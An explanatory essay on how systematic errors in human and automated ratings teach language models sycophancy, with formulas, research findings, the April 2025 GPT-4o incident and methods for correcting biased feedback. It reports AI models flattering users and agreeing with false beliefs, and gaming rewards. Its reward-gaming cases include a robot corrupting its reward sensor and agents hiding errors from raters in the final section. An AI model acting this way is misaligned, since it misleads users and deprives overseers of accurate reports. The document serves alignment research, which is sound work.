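# Correcting what a model learned from flawed feedback without having clean feedback

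## How flawed ratings become a habit of the model

Developers have people, other models or automatic tests rate a language model's answers, then train the model to give more of the kinds of answer that score well. Ratings contain mistakes, and some are systematic. For instance, a rater may tend to prefer answers that agree with the person asking. A model trained on such ratings learns a tendency to agree, along with everything useful in the ratings.

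Developers can't fix flawed ratings by collecting better ones when the task is too hard for people to judge, or when nobody has noticed the fault yet. What they can do instead is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The best-documented fault learned from flawed ratings is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

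### From ratings to a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. The model can then continue almost any passage, but it does not yet behave as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into the one behind ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

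Many reward signals go back to comparisons. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. From a large number of such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that assigns a number to any response and so predicts which of two responses people would prefer. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) is the score of response y, then

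P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)])).

When two responses have equal scores, raters are equally likely to choose either one. They choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and 88% of the time when it leads by two. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Once the reward model exists, it can score any number of new responses that no person has read, and a bias in a few thousand human choices becomes part of all those scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

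### Proxy reward and true reward

Training uses a score called the proxy reward, R. The true reward, R*, is the score the same output would get from a judge who applied the developers' intentions without error. Nobody can observe R* directly. The notation comes from Anthropic's list of open problems, *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*. In its example, R records which answers fallible annotators judge correct, and R* records which answers are actually correct. Clean feedback means labels or scores that match R* on the given task.

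The reward R need not come from people. Developers often train coding models on hidden tests. The model proposes a patch (a change to a program) and earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes how wrong patches can pass and correct patches can fail. Some tests pass only if a message has the exact wording used in the original project, even though the task description never gave the model that wording. If such tests reject some correct patches and accept others, the reward favours the patches that happen to match the unstated wording.

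The damage an error does depends on its pattern. Random errors are independent of the content being judged. Suppose that perfectly informed people would prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and that each rater presses the wrong button one time in five. A then wins 68% of the recorded comparisons. The reward model learns a smaller difference between A and B, about 0.75 points instead of 1.39, but it still ranks A above B, and more ratings make that ranking more reliable.

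Systematic error depends on some feature of the prompt or the response. Suppose a correct answer scores half a point higher than a false one that agrees with the user, and so would win 62% of comparisons. If raters add a full point to any answer that agrees with the user, the correct answer wins only 38% of the time, and the false one now ranks higher. More ratings from the same raters only give a more precise estimate of that 38%. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) draws a similar line between uniform label noise, for which machine learning has many treatments, and errors that depend on the instance, which are much harder to address.

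A capable model does not copy every error in its training labels. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest that it copies the errors that form simple patterns, because neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first. If a pretrained model already has a good grasp of correct arithmetic, "give the right sum" is a simpler account of the ratings than "give the right sum, except in these scattered cases", so the model may not learn the scattered errors. An error such as "agreement is good" is itself a simple pattern that accounts for many ratings, so the model learns it because fitting it lowers the training loss considerably. This argument is a conjecture with some experimental support, and it implies that the errors most worth removing are the least likely to disappear without intervention.

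The problem can be worse in a more capable model. Anthropic compares such a model to a student tested by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn which answers get high marks even while knowing that those answers are flawed. Similarly, a model that can predict the difference R − R* can raise its score by exploiting it.

The usual signs of successful training don't reveal flawed feedback. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) reports a small demonstration with an image classifier. The experimenters added a fixed visual patch to the training images of one class and changed nothing else in the procedure. Training loss kept falling and then settled, while accuracy on clean images of that class declined. The loss didn't reflect this decline because it measures fit to R, which was itself flawed.

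### Degrees of clean feedback

"No clean feedback" covers several situations. In the strictest one, the developer has the model and the flawed ratings but no label known to be correct, so it cannot even check the result. Often the developer also has a description of the bias. For example, a company may know that its raters favour agreement without knowing which ratings are wrong.

A hundred answers carefully checked by experts are far too few to train a model from scratch, but they may be enough to estimate the size of a bias or choose between two corrections. A developer may also have many correct labels, but only for easy cases. People can mark school mathematics reliably, but research mathematics much less so. A developer might train a model on school mathematics in the hope that the skill carries over to research mathematics, and Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalization.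 Anthropic thinks this approach is especially useful when ratings of the hard cases are systematically wrong, because the model is never trained on those errors.

All of these build on what the model learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues argue that a strong model probably already represents what good code or an honest answer is, so a supervisor's feedback only has to elicit that knowledge, not teach it. Whether flawed feedback can elicit it, or whether the bias can at least be detected from the ratings themselves, is a separate question from how the model learns the bias.

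### Why a small bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a mathematical account of that step. They start from the standard objective of RLHF, in which training seeks the highest average reward and pays a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The base policy, π_base, is the model as it stands before training on the reward begins, with supervised fine-tuning already behind it. If training solved this objective exactly, the probability of answer y to prompt x would become

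π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here r(x, y) is the score that the proxy reward gives the answer, and β is the optimization pressure, or how strongly training favours high scores. Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers; dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the weight the model already gives each answer by a factor that rises exponentially with the answer's score.

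For example, suppose a user's prompt states a false belief. The base policy agrees with it in 30% of its answers and corrects it in 70%. The proxy reward gives every agreeing answer one point more than every correction and makes no other distinction between answers. With corrections scored 0 and agreement scored 1, the formula leaves the weight of corrections at 0.70 and multiplies the weight of agreement by exp(β).

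| β | Weight of agreement | Weight of correction | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 54% |
| 2 | 2.22 | 0.70 | 76% |
| 3 | 6.03 | 0.70 | 90% |

The result depends only on the product of β and the reward gap. A gap of a tenth of a point, which corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time, gives the same 54% at β = 10 and 76% at β = 20. A preference too slight to notice by reading comparisons can therefore dominate the trained model's behaviour if β is high enough and no other part of the reward opposes it.

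The general result covers any behaviour g that one can measure in an answer. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the average of g by

Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance runs over answers from the base policy. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So a behaviour becomes more common exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, it goes together with a large exponential weight. At low pressure the expression simplifies to β · Cov(g, r), and for a yes-or-no behaviour such as agreement its sign depends only on whether agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

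Training can make a model agree more often even if raters don't value agreement itself. If the base policy's agreeing answers happen to be warmer or better written than its corrections, rewarding warmth or good writing will also increase agreement.

For yes-or-no behaviours, the same theorem shows how the change depends on the base policy. If p is the share of base answers that agree with the user, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers, then that share changes by p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z. In the example at β = 1, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 / 1.52, or 24 percentage points, which raises the share from 30% to 54%. Had the base policy agreed in only 1% of its answers, the same reward gap would have raised the share to just under 3%. The bias therefore has little effect on a model that is nearly certain of the truth whatever the user believes.

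High pressure can also reverse the direction of the drift. The weights are exponential, so a few answers with extreme scores can outweigh the average. Suppose agreement always scores 1, while one correction in a hundred is brilliant and scores 10, and the rest score 0. Agreement has the higher average, so weak pressure increases it. At β = 1, however, the brilliant corrections get so much weight that they displace agreement. A developer who knows only the average scores can predict the drift under weak pressure but may be wrong about high pressure.

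The theory also traces the reward gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can create the gap, and if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the gap equals the average log-odds that agreement wins those comparisons. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. For example, if nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction with probability 60% and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons. Its average reward is still slightly lower than that of correction, because the few near-certain losses lower the average log-odds more than the many narrow wins raise it. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters badly, the link between log-odds and the gap holds only if the raters' tilt toward agreement is larger than the error of fit.

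Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may lean towards agreement because a supportive answer simply feels better or because they share the user's misconception. The second cause would be strongest where the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as users of a chat product do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

A reward model can also affect which answers users get without any further training. In best-of-N selection, the developer draws N answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Selection uses only the ranking, so the size of the reward gap doesn't matter. In the example above, every agreeing answer outranks every correction, so the selected answer corrects the user only if all N draws do. The rate of agreement is therefore 1 − 0.7^N, which is 51% for two draws, 76% for four, and more than 99% for sixteen. Real scores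 overlap, so agreement rises more slowly with N, but selection still favors it, as training does.

### How often the reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such a gap. They took factual questions from public benchmarks and added pressure from the user, either a tentative wrong suggestion ("I think the answer is…") or a challenge to an answer the model had already given. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, 64 with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 with public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

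On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. This share was similar across benchmarks and reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On the other prompts, which were the majority, corrections scored higher.

To check whether the gap predicts behaviour, they then divided the prompts by its sign and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N increased, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and less common where it had favoured correction. Across all the prompts, a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

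These results are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The two instructions may have produced answers that differ in style as well as stance, and the experiment does not control for length or sentiment, so an encouraging tone or fewer hedges could account for part of the measured gap. The reward models are small compared with commercial ones, and the formula assumes unlimited comparison data and exact optimization. Shapira and colleagues use the same theory to derive a penalty on agreement that would prevent the growth, but they did not train a model with it.

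### What human preferences contribute, and what was there before

The older evidence that human ratings carry this bias comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023. All five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, were sycophantic. When a user challenged correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's wrong suggestion lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

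"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a dataset in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful response. A language model described each pair in terms of 23 features, such as whether one response was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs, and a logistic regression estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. It made a response more likely to be preferred, as did truthfulness, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. The regression predicted held-out choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data, so the 23 features captured most of what that model could learn.

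Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It did much better when the correction explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher in 45% of cases. Crowdworkers, who had no access to the internet, also became less reliable as the misconceptions grew harder. Part of the apparent preference for flattery therefore comes from an inability to tell which answer is true.

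Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2's feedback on users' work became more biased, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. Best-of-N selection with the same reward model, however, reduced some forms of sycophancy. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute as well.

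*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, late 2026) distinguishes agreeing with a user's valid claim from agreeing with an invalid one. In hh-rlhf, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement involved valid claims, where agreeing is right.

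A tilt of the size found in hh-rlhf could still matter. Excluding ties, the split of 35.5 to 24.9 implies a reward gap of about 0.35 points if nothing else separated the responses. At β = 3, such a gap would raise the 30% in the earlier example to 55%. But the average is a poor guide to any one kind of prompt. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset in which most user claims are valid may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model a general association between agreement and reward, which it then applies to false claims.

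The evidence on earlier stages comes from models whose developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three such families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it level or lowered it in the other five. On questions of opinion, OLMo 3's score rose from 79.6% after fine-tuning to 81.8% after preference training. It then rose to 93.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so a later rise need not come from human preferences either.

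Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the disagreement over whether sycophancy originates in pretraining or later by separating two behaviours. The first is deference to a claim in the prompt. Every pretrained model they tested already showed it, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. The second is capitulation, in which the model drops its answer because the user objects. Pretrained models largely kept their answers under a bare objection, but every model that had gone through later training dropped them more often than its pretrained ancestor. Studies that measure only one of these behaviours will therefore reach different conclusions about the origin of sycophancy, depending on which one they measure.

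These findings fit the formula for the trained policy, which depends on how often the base policy already agrees and how the reward scores agreement. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning determine how often the base policy agrees. Biased preferences affect the reward, and how much agreement they add varies with the dataset and the prompt. Completely removing the bias from the ratings would therefore stop agreement from growing but leave its starting rate unchanged, unless the corrected reward also scored agreeing with a false belief lower than correcting it.

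### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind began on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

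The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable responses, probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

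Adding a mostly useful signal can train a model to agree with false beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores agreeing with a user's false belief one point lower than correcting it, while the user signal scores agreeing two points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, agreement scores 0.4 points lower overall, so training reduces it. If only the weights change, to 0.6 and 0.4, agreement scores 0.2 points higher and training increases it. OpenAI did not give the actual weights in its account and called its diagnosis an early assessment, so the episode illustrates this mechanism but does not measure its effect.

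OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Those trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the same kind of signal that had been part of the training reward, so a bias in users' approval could raise scores in both training and testing. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. It released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

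### Testing a correction when the truth is hidden

Methods for correcting flawed feedback are meant for cases where nobody knows the right answers, so nobody can tell whether they have worked. Researchers therefore test them on tasks whose answers they do know. They inject a bias into the ratings, keep the correct answers out of training, apply the correction, and compare the resulting model's answers with the correct ones. Anthropic also recommends making sure that the model understands the injected errors, for example by describing them in its instructions. Otherwise the method may appear to work only because the model never discovered errors it could exploit.

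Harris and colleagues ran a test of this kind with one-digit additions. The model was given a sum and a user's proposed answer, and had to classify the answer as right or wrong. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for approving one, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and represented how easily the evaluator was swayed. Their correction added a label to each training prompt that described the evaluator's suggestibility. At test time they set the label to zero, a value that never appeared in training. Models trained without labels were 51.5% accurate. Models trained with labels averaged 73.8%, but results varied widely, and the model learned to follow the label in only six of the nine training runs.

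The untrained model already had an accuracy of 52.6%, so the flawed reward failed to remove existing sycophancy rather than creating it. The reward gap may explain why. If s was spread evenly over its range, approving a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it, so a model with no access to s had no incentive to change. An injected bias should be strong enough to do visible harm before researchers use it to evaluate a correction method.

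Keeping the answers hidden is difficult because researchers look at the final comparison and then adjust their method. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated against the correct labels many times while developing theirs. As a safeguard, they held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks until late in the project. They also name two ways a staged test may be easier than the real problem. Their supervisors were small models, and a strong model may be less likely to imitate their mistakes than familiar human ones. The strong model's pretraining data also included a great deal of competent human work on the same tasks, which would not be true of tasks beyond human ability.

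Their experiments supplied the most common measure of success. A weak supervisor, a less capable model, labels the data. A strong student, a more capable model, trains on those labels. A second copy of the strong model trains on the correct labels and shows what was attainable. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor).

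If the supervisor is right on 60% of test questions, the student on 75% and the copy trained on correct labels on 80%, then the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did only as well as its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as the copy trained on correct labels. The PGR is negative if the student did worse than its supervisor.

PGR is an average over all questions, so it does not distinguish between kinds of error. A supervisor might be right on 80% of questions, make random errors on 15%, and err systematically in favour of the user's opinion on the other 5%. If a strong model would reach 100% when trained on correct labels, a student that corrected every random error but copied every systematic one would be right on 95% of questions and have a PGR of 0.75. It would still be wrong on every question where the supervisor had favoured the user's opinion over the truth.

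## What flawed ratings can and cannot reveal by themselves

A developer can sometimes recover the truth from faulty ratings without identifying the wrong ones. If the errors are random and the developer knows their rate, simple arithmetic can correct for them. Systematic errors are harder to correct, because raters who favour agreement by mistake and raters who value it for good reason can produce identical ratings. Several theorems describe how far this problem extends, and others what a developer has to assume to overcome it.

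### Undoing random flips

Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are correct, and that a rater who can tell which ones they are presses the wrong button 20% of the time. The rater then marks 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74, or 74%, of the answers as correct. If p is the true share, q the recorded share and ρ the flip rate, then

q = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p, and so p = (q − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ).

Here (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60 recovers the true share, 0.90, but the developer still doesn't know which answers the rater marked wrongly.

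Dividing by 0.60 also enlarges the sampling error, so the correction requires more data. Matching the precision of clean labels takes about six times as many ratings in this example, and nearly 70 times as many at a flip rate of 40%. At 50%, the ratings carry no information and the formula divides by zero. Above 50%, the formula works again, as long as the developer knows that the raters are wrong more often than right.

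Training a model requires a correction for each example as well as for the total. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), supply one by changing the loss, which is the penalty that training minimizes. Let ρ₊ be the probability that a truly positive example carries a negative label, and ρ₋ the probability of the reverse. Let ℓ(+) and ℓ(−) be the losses that the model's prediction would incur under a positive and a negative label. For an example recorded as positive, the corrected loss is

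[(1 − ρ₋) ℓ(+) − ρ₊ ℓ(−)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

For an example recorded as negative, the plus and minus subscripts swap. With both rates at 0.2, the formula multiplies the loss for the recorded label by 4/3 and subtracts a third of the loss for the opposite label. The result can be far off for a single example, but its average over the random flips equals the loss under the true label. With enough data, training on the noisy labels therefore leads to the same model as training on clean ones. The proof assumes that the rates are known and sum to less than 1, and the error bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

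The method suits preference data, where the label records which of two responses won and the prediction is the difference between their scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the loss is the logistic loss. Natarajan and colleagues show that this loss stays convex in that difference after correction, so it has no false minima there. In the earlier example, where raters' mistakes turned an 80% preference into 68%, the corrected loss would raise the score gap from 0.75 points back to 1.39.

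When the two error rates differ, ignoring them can also change which answers a classifier accepts. If a grader passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, a classifier trained on its uncorrected verdicts would accept any answer with more than a one-in-three chance of being right, when the threshold should be one in two.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied the same idea to an automatic grader. Their agent performs tasks on a desktop computer, and a vision-language model checks the final screenshot and gives a reward of 1 if the task seems complete and 0 if not. They subtract the grader's false-positive rate from this reward, then divide the result by 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. Training with the corrected reward raised success on OSWorld, a desktop-task benchmark,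 from 28.3% to 43.2%. Across three benchmarks, the average gain was 12.6 percentage points over the untrained agent and 5.1 over training with the raw reward.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems that the truth can be recovered from flawed ratings. Sumyk and Kosovan got the error rates from a third of the tasks, which they set aside and labelled correctly, so the method did use clean feedback. If the error rates are constant, the correction only rescales and shifts the raw reward. The agent that succeeds most often then has the highest average reward with or without the correction, so the extra 5.1 points probably come from how the scale and offset of the reward affected training. The rates may also change, since an agent trained against the grader may learn to produce screens that the grader wrongly accepts.

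The corrected loss cannot account for errors of that kind. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) points out that this loss depends on an example only through the model's score for it. Two answers with the same score get the same correction, even if one flatters the user and raters misjudge flattering answers far more often.

A developer who doesn't know the pattern of errors can assume a limit on how many there are. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, let an adversary see each comparison and flip up to C of K labels. Their bound on the learner's total loss has one part that grows with the square root of K and another that grows in proportion to C. If C is fixed, the bound on average loss per comparison shrinks toward zero as K grows. But when a bias affects a fixed share of comparisons, C grows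 in proportion to K, and the part of the average bound due to flipped labels doesn't shrink.

### Estimating the error rates without the answers

Developers rarely know the error rates, and *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) notes that they are difficult to estimate. One classic solution is to have several raters judge the same items. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) developed this approach for patient records, where several observers report the same fact and the true value isn't available. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, often the majority vote. It estimates each observer's error rate from that guess, then improves the guess by giving more weight to reliable observers. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. Later researchers have also fitted noise models with help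 from a strong model's predictions.

The method works because independent raters agree mainly through the truth. Suppose three raters judge yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to err in either direction, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Write m for twice a rater's accuracy minus 1, which gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If their errors are independent, two raters agree with probability (1 + m₁m₂)/2. The pairs then agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, and anyone can observe these rates without an answer key. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives the products 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The accuracy of the best rater follows from

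m₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64,

so m₁ is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90%. The other two follow in the same way.

The square root of 0.64 is also −0.8, so three raters with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other as often as three with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. No amount of agreement data can distinguish the two cases, so we have to assume that the raters are right more often than wrong. This assumption is mild for most purposes.

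Shared bias is a more serious difficulty. Suppose that on 30% of the questions the user has suggested a wrong answer and all three raters endorse it, while on the rest each rater errs independently 10% of the time. Each rater is right on only 63% of the questions. Any two agree on 30% + 0.7 × 82% = 87.4% of them, and the calculation above turns this into an estimated accuracy of 93% because it counts the raters' shared errors as evidence that they are right. The independent-error model fits the three raters' pattern of agreement perfectly, so the fit doesn't reveal the mistake.

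More raters would help only if some of them lacked the bias. That is unlikely for sycophancy, since the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study tended to favor sycophantic responses across thousands of comparisons.

### One set of ratings, two explanations

Comparing two answers shows why these methods have difficulty with systematic error. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, an answer that agrees with the user's false belief is worth 0, and raters add 1.5 points for agreement. The raters then act as if the agreeing answer were half a point better, and under the Bradley–Terry model they choose it 62% of the time. Unbiased raters would also choose it 62% of the time if it really were worth half a point more.

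| | Biased raters | Unbiased raters |
|---|---|---|
| True worth of the correct answer | 1 | 0 |
| True worth of the agreeing answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| Points that raters add for agreement | 1.5 | 0 |
| Lead of the agreeing answer in raters' eyes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| How often the agreeing answer wins | 62% | 62% |

Both explanations predict 62%, so collecting more comparisons cannot distinguish them. Ratings depend only on the sum of worth and bias, so moving any amount from one to the other changes no probabilities.

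Which explanation is correct matters a great deal once training begins. If a base policy agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time and the optimization pressure β is 3, training on the recorded preference raises agreement to 66%. If the raters are biased, training on the true reward would instead lower it to 2%.

Comparisons in which the user's belief is true add some information. The agreeing answer is then also correct, so raters put it 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 points ahead of an answer that contradicts the user, and choose it 92% of the time. A developer who knows which users are right can combine this lead with the 0.5-point lead that the agreeing answer has when the user is wrong. Half the sum of the two leads is 1.5, the effect of agreement, and half their difference is 1, the effect of correctness. So ratings can show that raters reward agreement, and by how much, but not whether that reward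 is a mistake, because a developer who wanted agreement for its own sake would hope to see the same numbers.

### Why simplicity does not settle the question

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this fails in inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function R, which holds the person's preferences, and a planner p, which turns preferences into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

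Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because one can always define a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data would not solve the problem.

Such a planner looks contrived, and a preference for simple explanations might be expected to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They then consider three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour. In terms of ratings:

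- The raters want nothing, and their choices are pure habit.
- The raters are perfectly rational, and want exactly what they chose.
- The raters are perfectly irrational, and always choose what they want least.

Each of these absurd explanations is easy to build from any explanation that fits the raters' behaviour. For example, running the sensible account, with its realistic preferences and biases, produces that behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn it into "they want exactly this" or either of the others. The same few lines could be added to the shortest explanation that fits, so the absurd explanations are at most slightly longer than that one. The sensible account also has a mirror image, in which the raters want the opposite and pursue it backwards. It produces the same behaviour and is about equally simple.

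Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is considerably longer than the absurd ones, though they leave this claim as a conjecture. The sensible account must specify the size of every bias in every situation, for example that an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character.

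Despite the theorem, people infer what others want all the time, and often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which don't come from observing behaviour alone. A system that infers preferences needs such assumptions too. Methods that use no outside labels leave a similar ambiguity about which of a model's concepts they have found.

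The absurd explanations matter less in practice than the example with agreement, because few developers would believe that raters want the opposite of everything they choose. But one of the three explanations is that raters want what they chose, and standard RLHF assumes this, with some allowance for noise.

### What cross-checking can add

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that receives rewards directly but cannot be sure they are accurate. In each state, a corruption function turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

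"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with the best possible behaviour. If corruption can take any form, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent behaves identically in both worlds because it can't tell them apart, so the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. For example, a robot that observes high reward in the shower might suspect that this reward is corrupt and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes could be the corrupt one.

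An agent can do badly even when few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues next consider an agent that knows that only a few states are corrupt, can move freely between states, and treats each reward it observes only as evidence. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best given its prior beliefs. In some worlds consistent with everything it has seen, that state is corrupt and nearly worthless. The agent can lose 99% of the achievable reward if just two of 100 suspect states are corrupt.

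The agent is stuck because it observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never receives evidence against a falsely high reading. If it can also observe that reward from other states, it can compare the readings. Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and from both states the agent reads the first state's reward as 0 and the second's as 1. If at most one state gives corrupt readings, these readings must be correct. Even then, if the agent could read only the reward of its current state, three of the four possible pairs of rewards would remain possible.

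In general, the agent can learn every true reward if it can view each state either from one vantage point known to be safe, or from more than 2q vantage points of which at most q are corrupt, by taking a majority vote. For ratings, this suggests checking each answer with several sources, such as experts, automatic tests and raters who don't know the user's opinion. With five sources, the majority would be right even if two were bad and made the same mistakes, whereas Dawid and Skene's method can fail when sources share mistakes.

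Cross-checking sources requires every good source to be right about everything it reports, and someone has to know how many sources could be bad. Everitt and colleagues designed this assumption for faulty sensors and say that irrational people and biased evaluations probably call for a different one. Cross-checking doesn't help if all the sources are corrupt in the same way, as with a thousand raters who all favour agreement, because each of them counts as a corrupt source.

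### Raters who see only part of the work

Even unbiased raters can mislead training if they cannot see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case. If raters see everything and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, their choices determine the value of every course of action up to a constant, which does not affect which course is best. If they see only a log or a final message, they have to judge by what they believe happened.

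In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics software and can hide error messages from the user. A log without errors might mean that the agent never tried the installation, or that it tried, failed and hid the failure. If raters think hiding is unlikely, they prefer the clean log to one with an error in it, and RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors. In another example, raters are too suspicious of a silent log, so the agent learns to print long reports that they would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF under such conditions misses the best behaviour, either raters overrate the agent's work more than they would under the best behaviour, or the agent gives up real value to avoid being underrated, or both.

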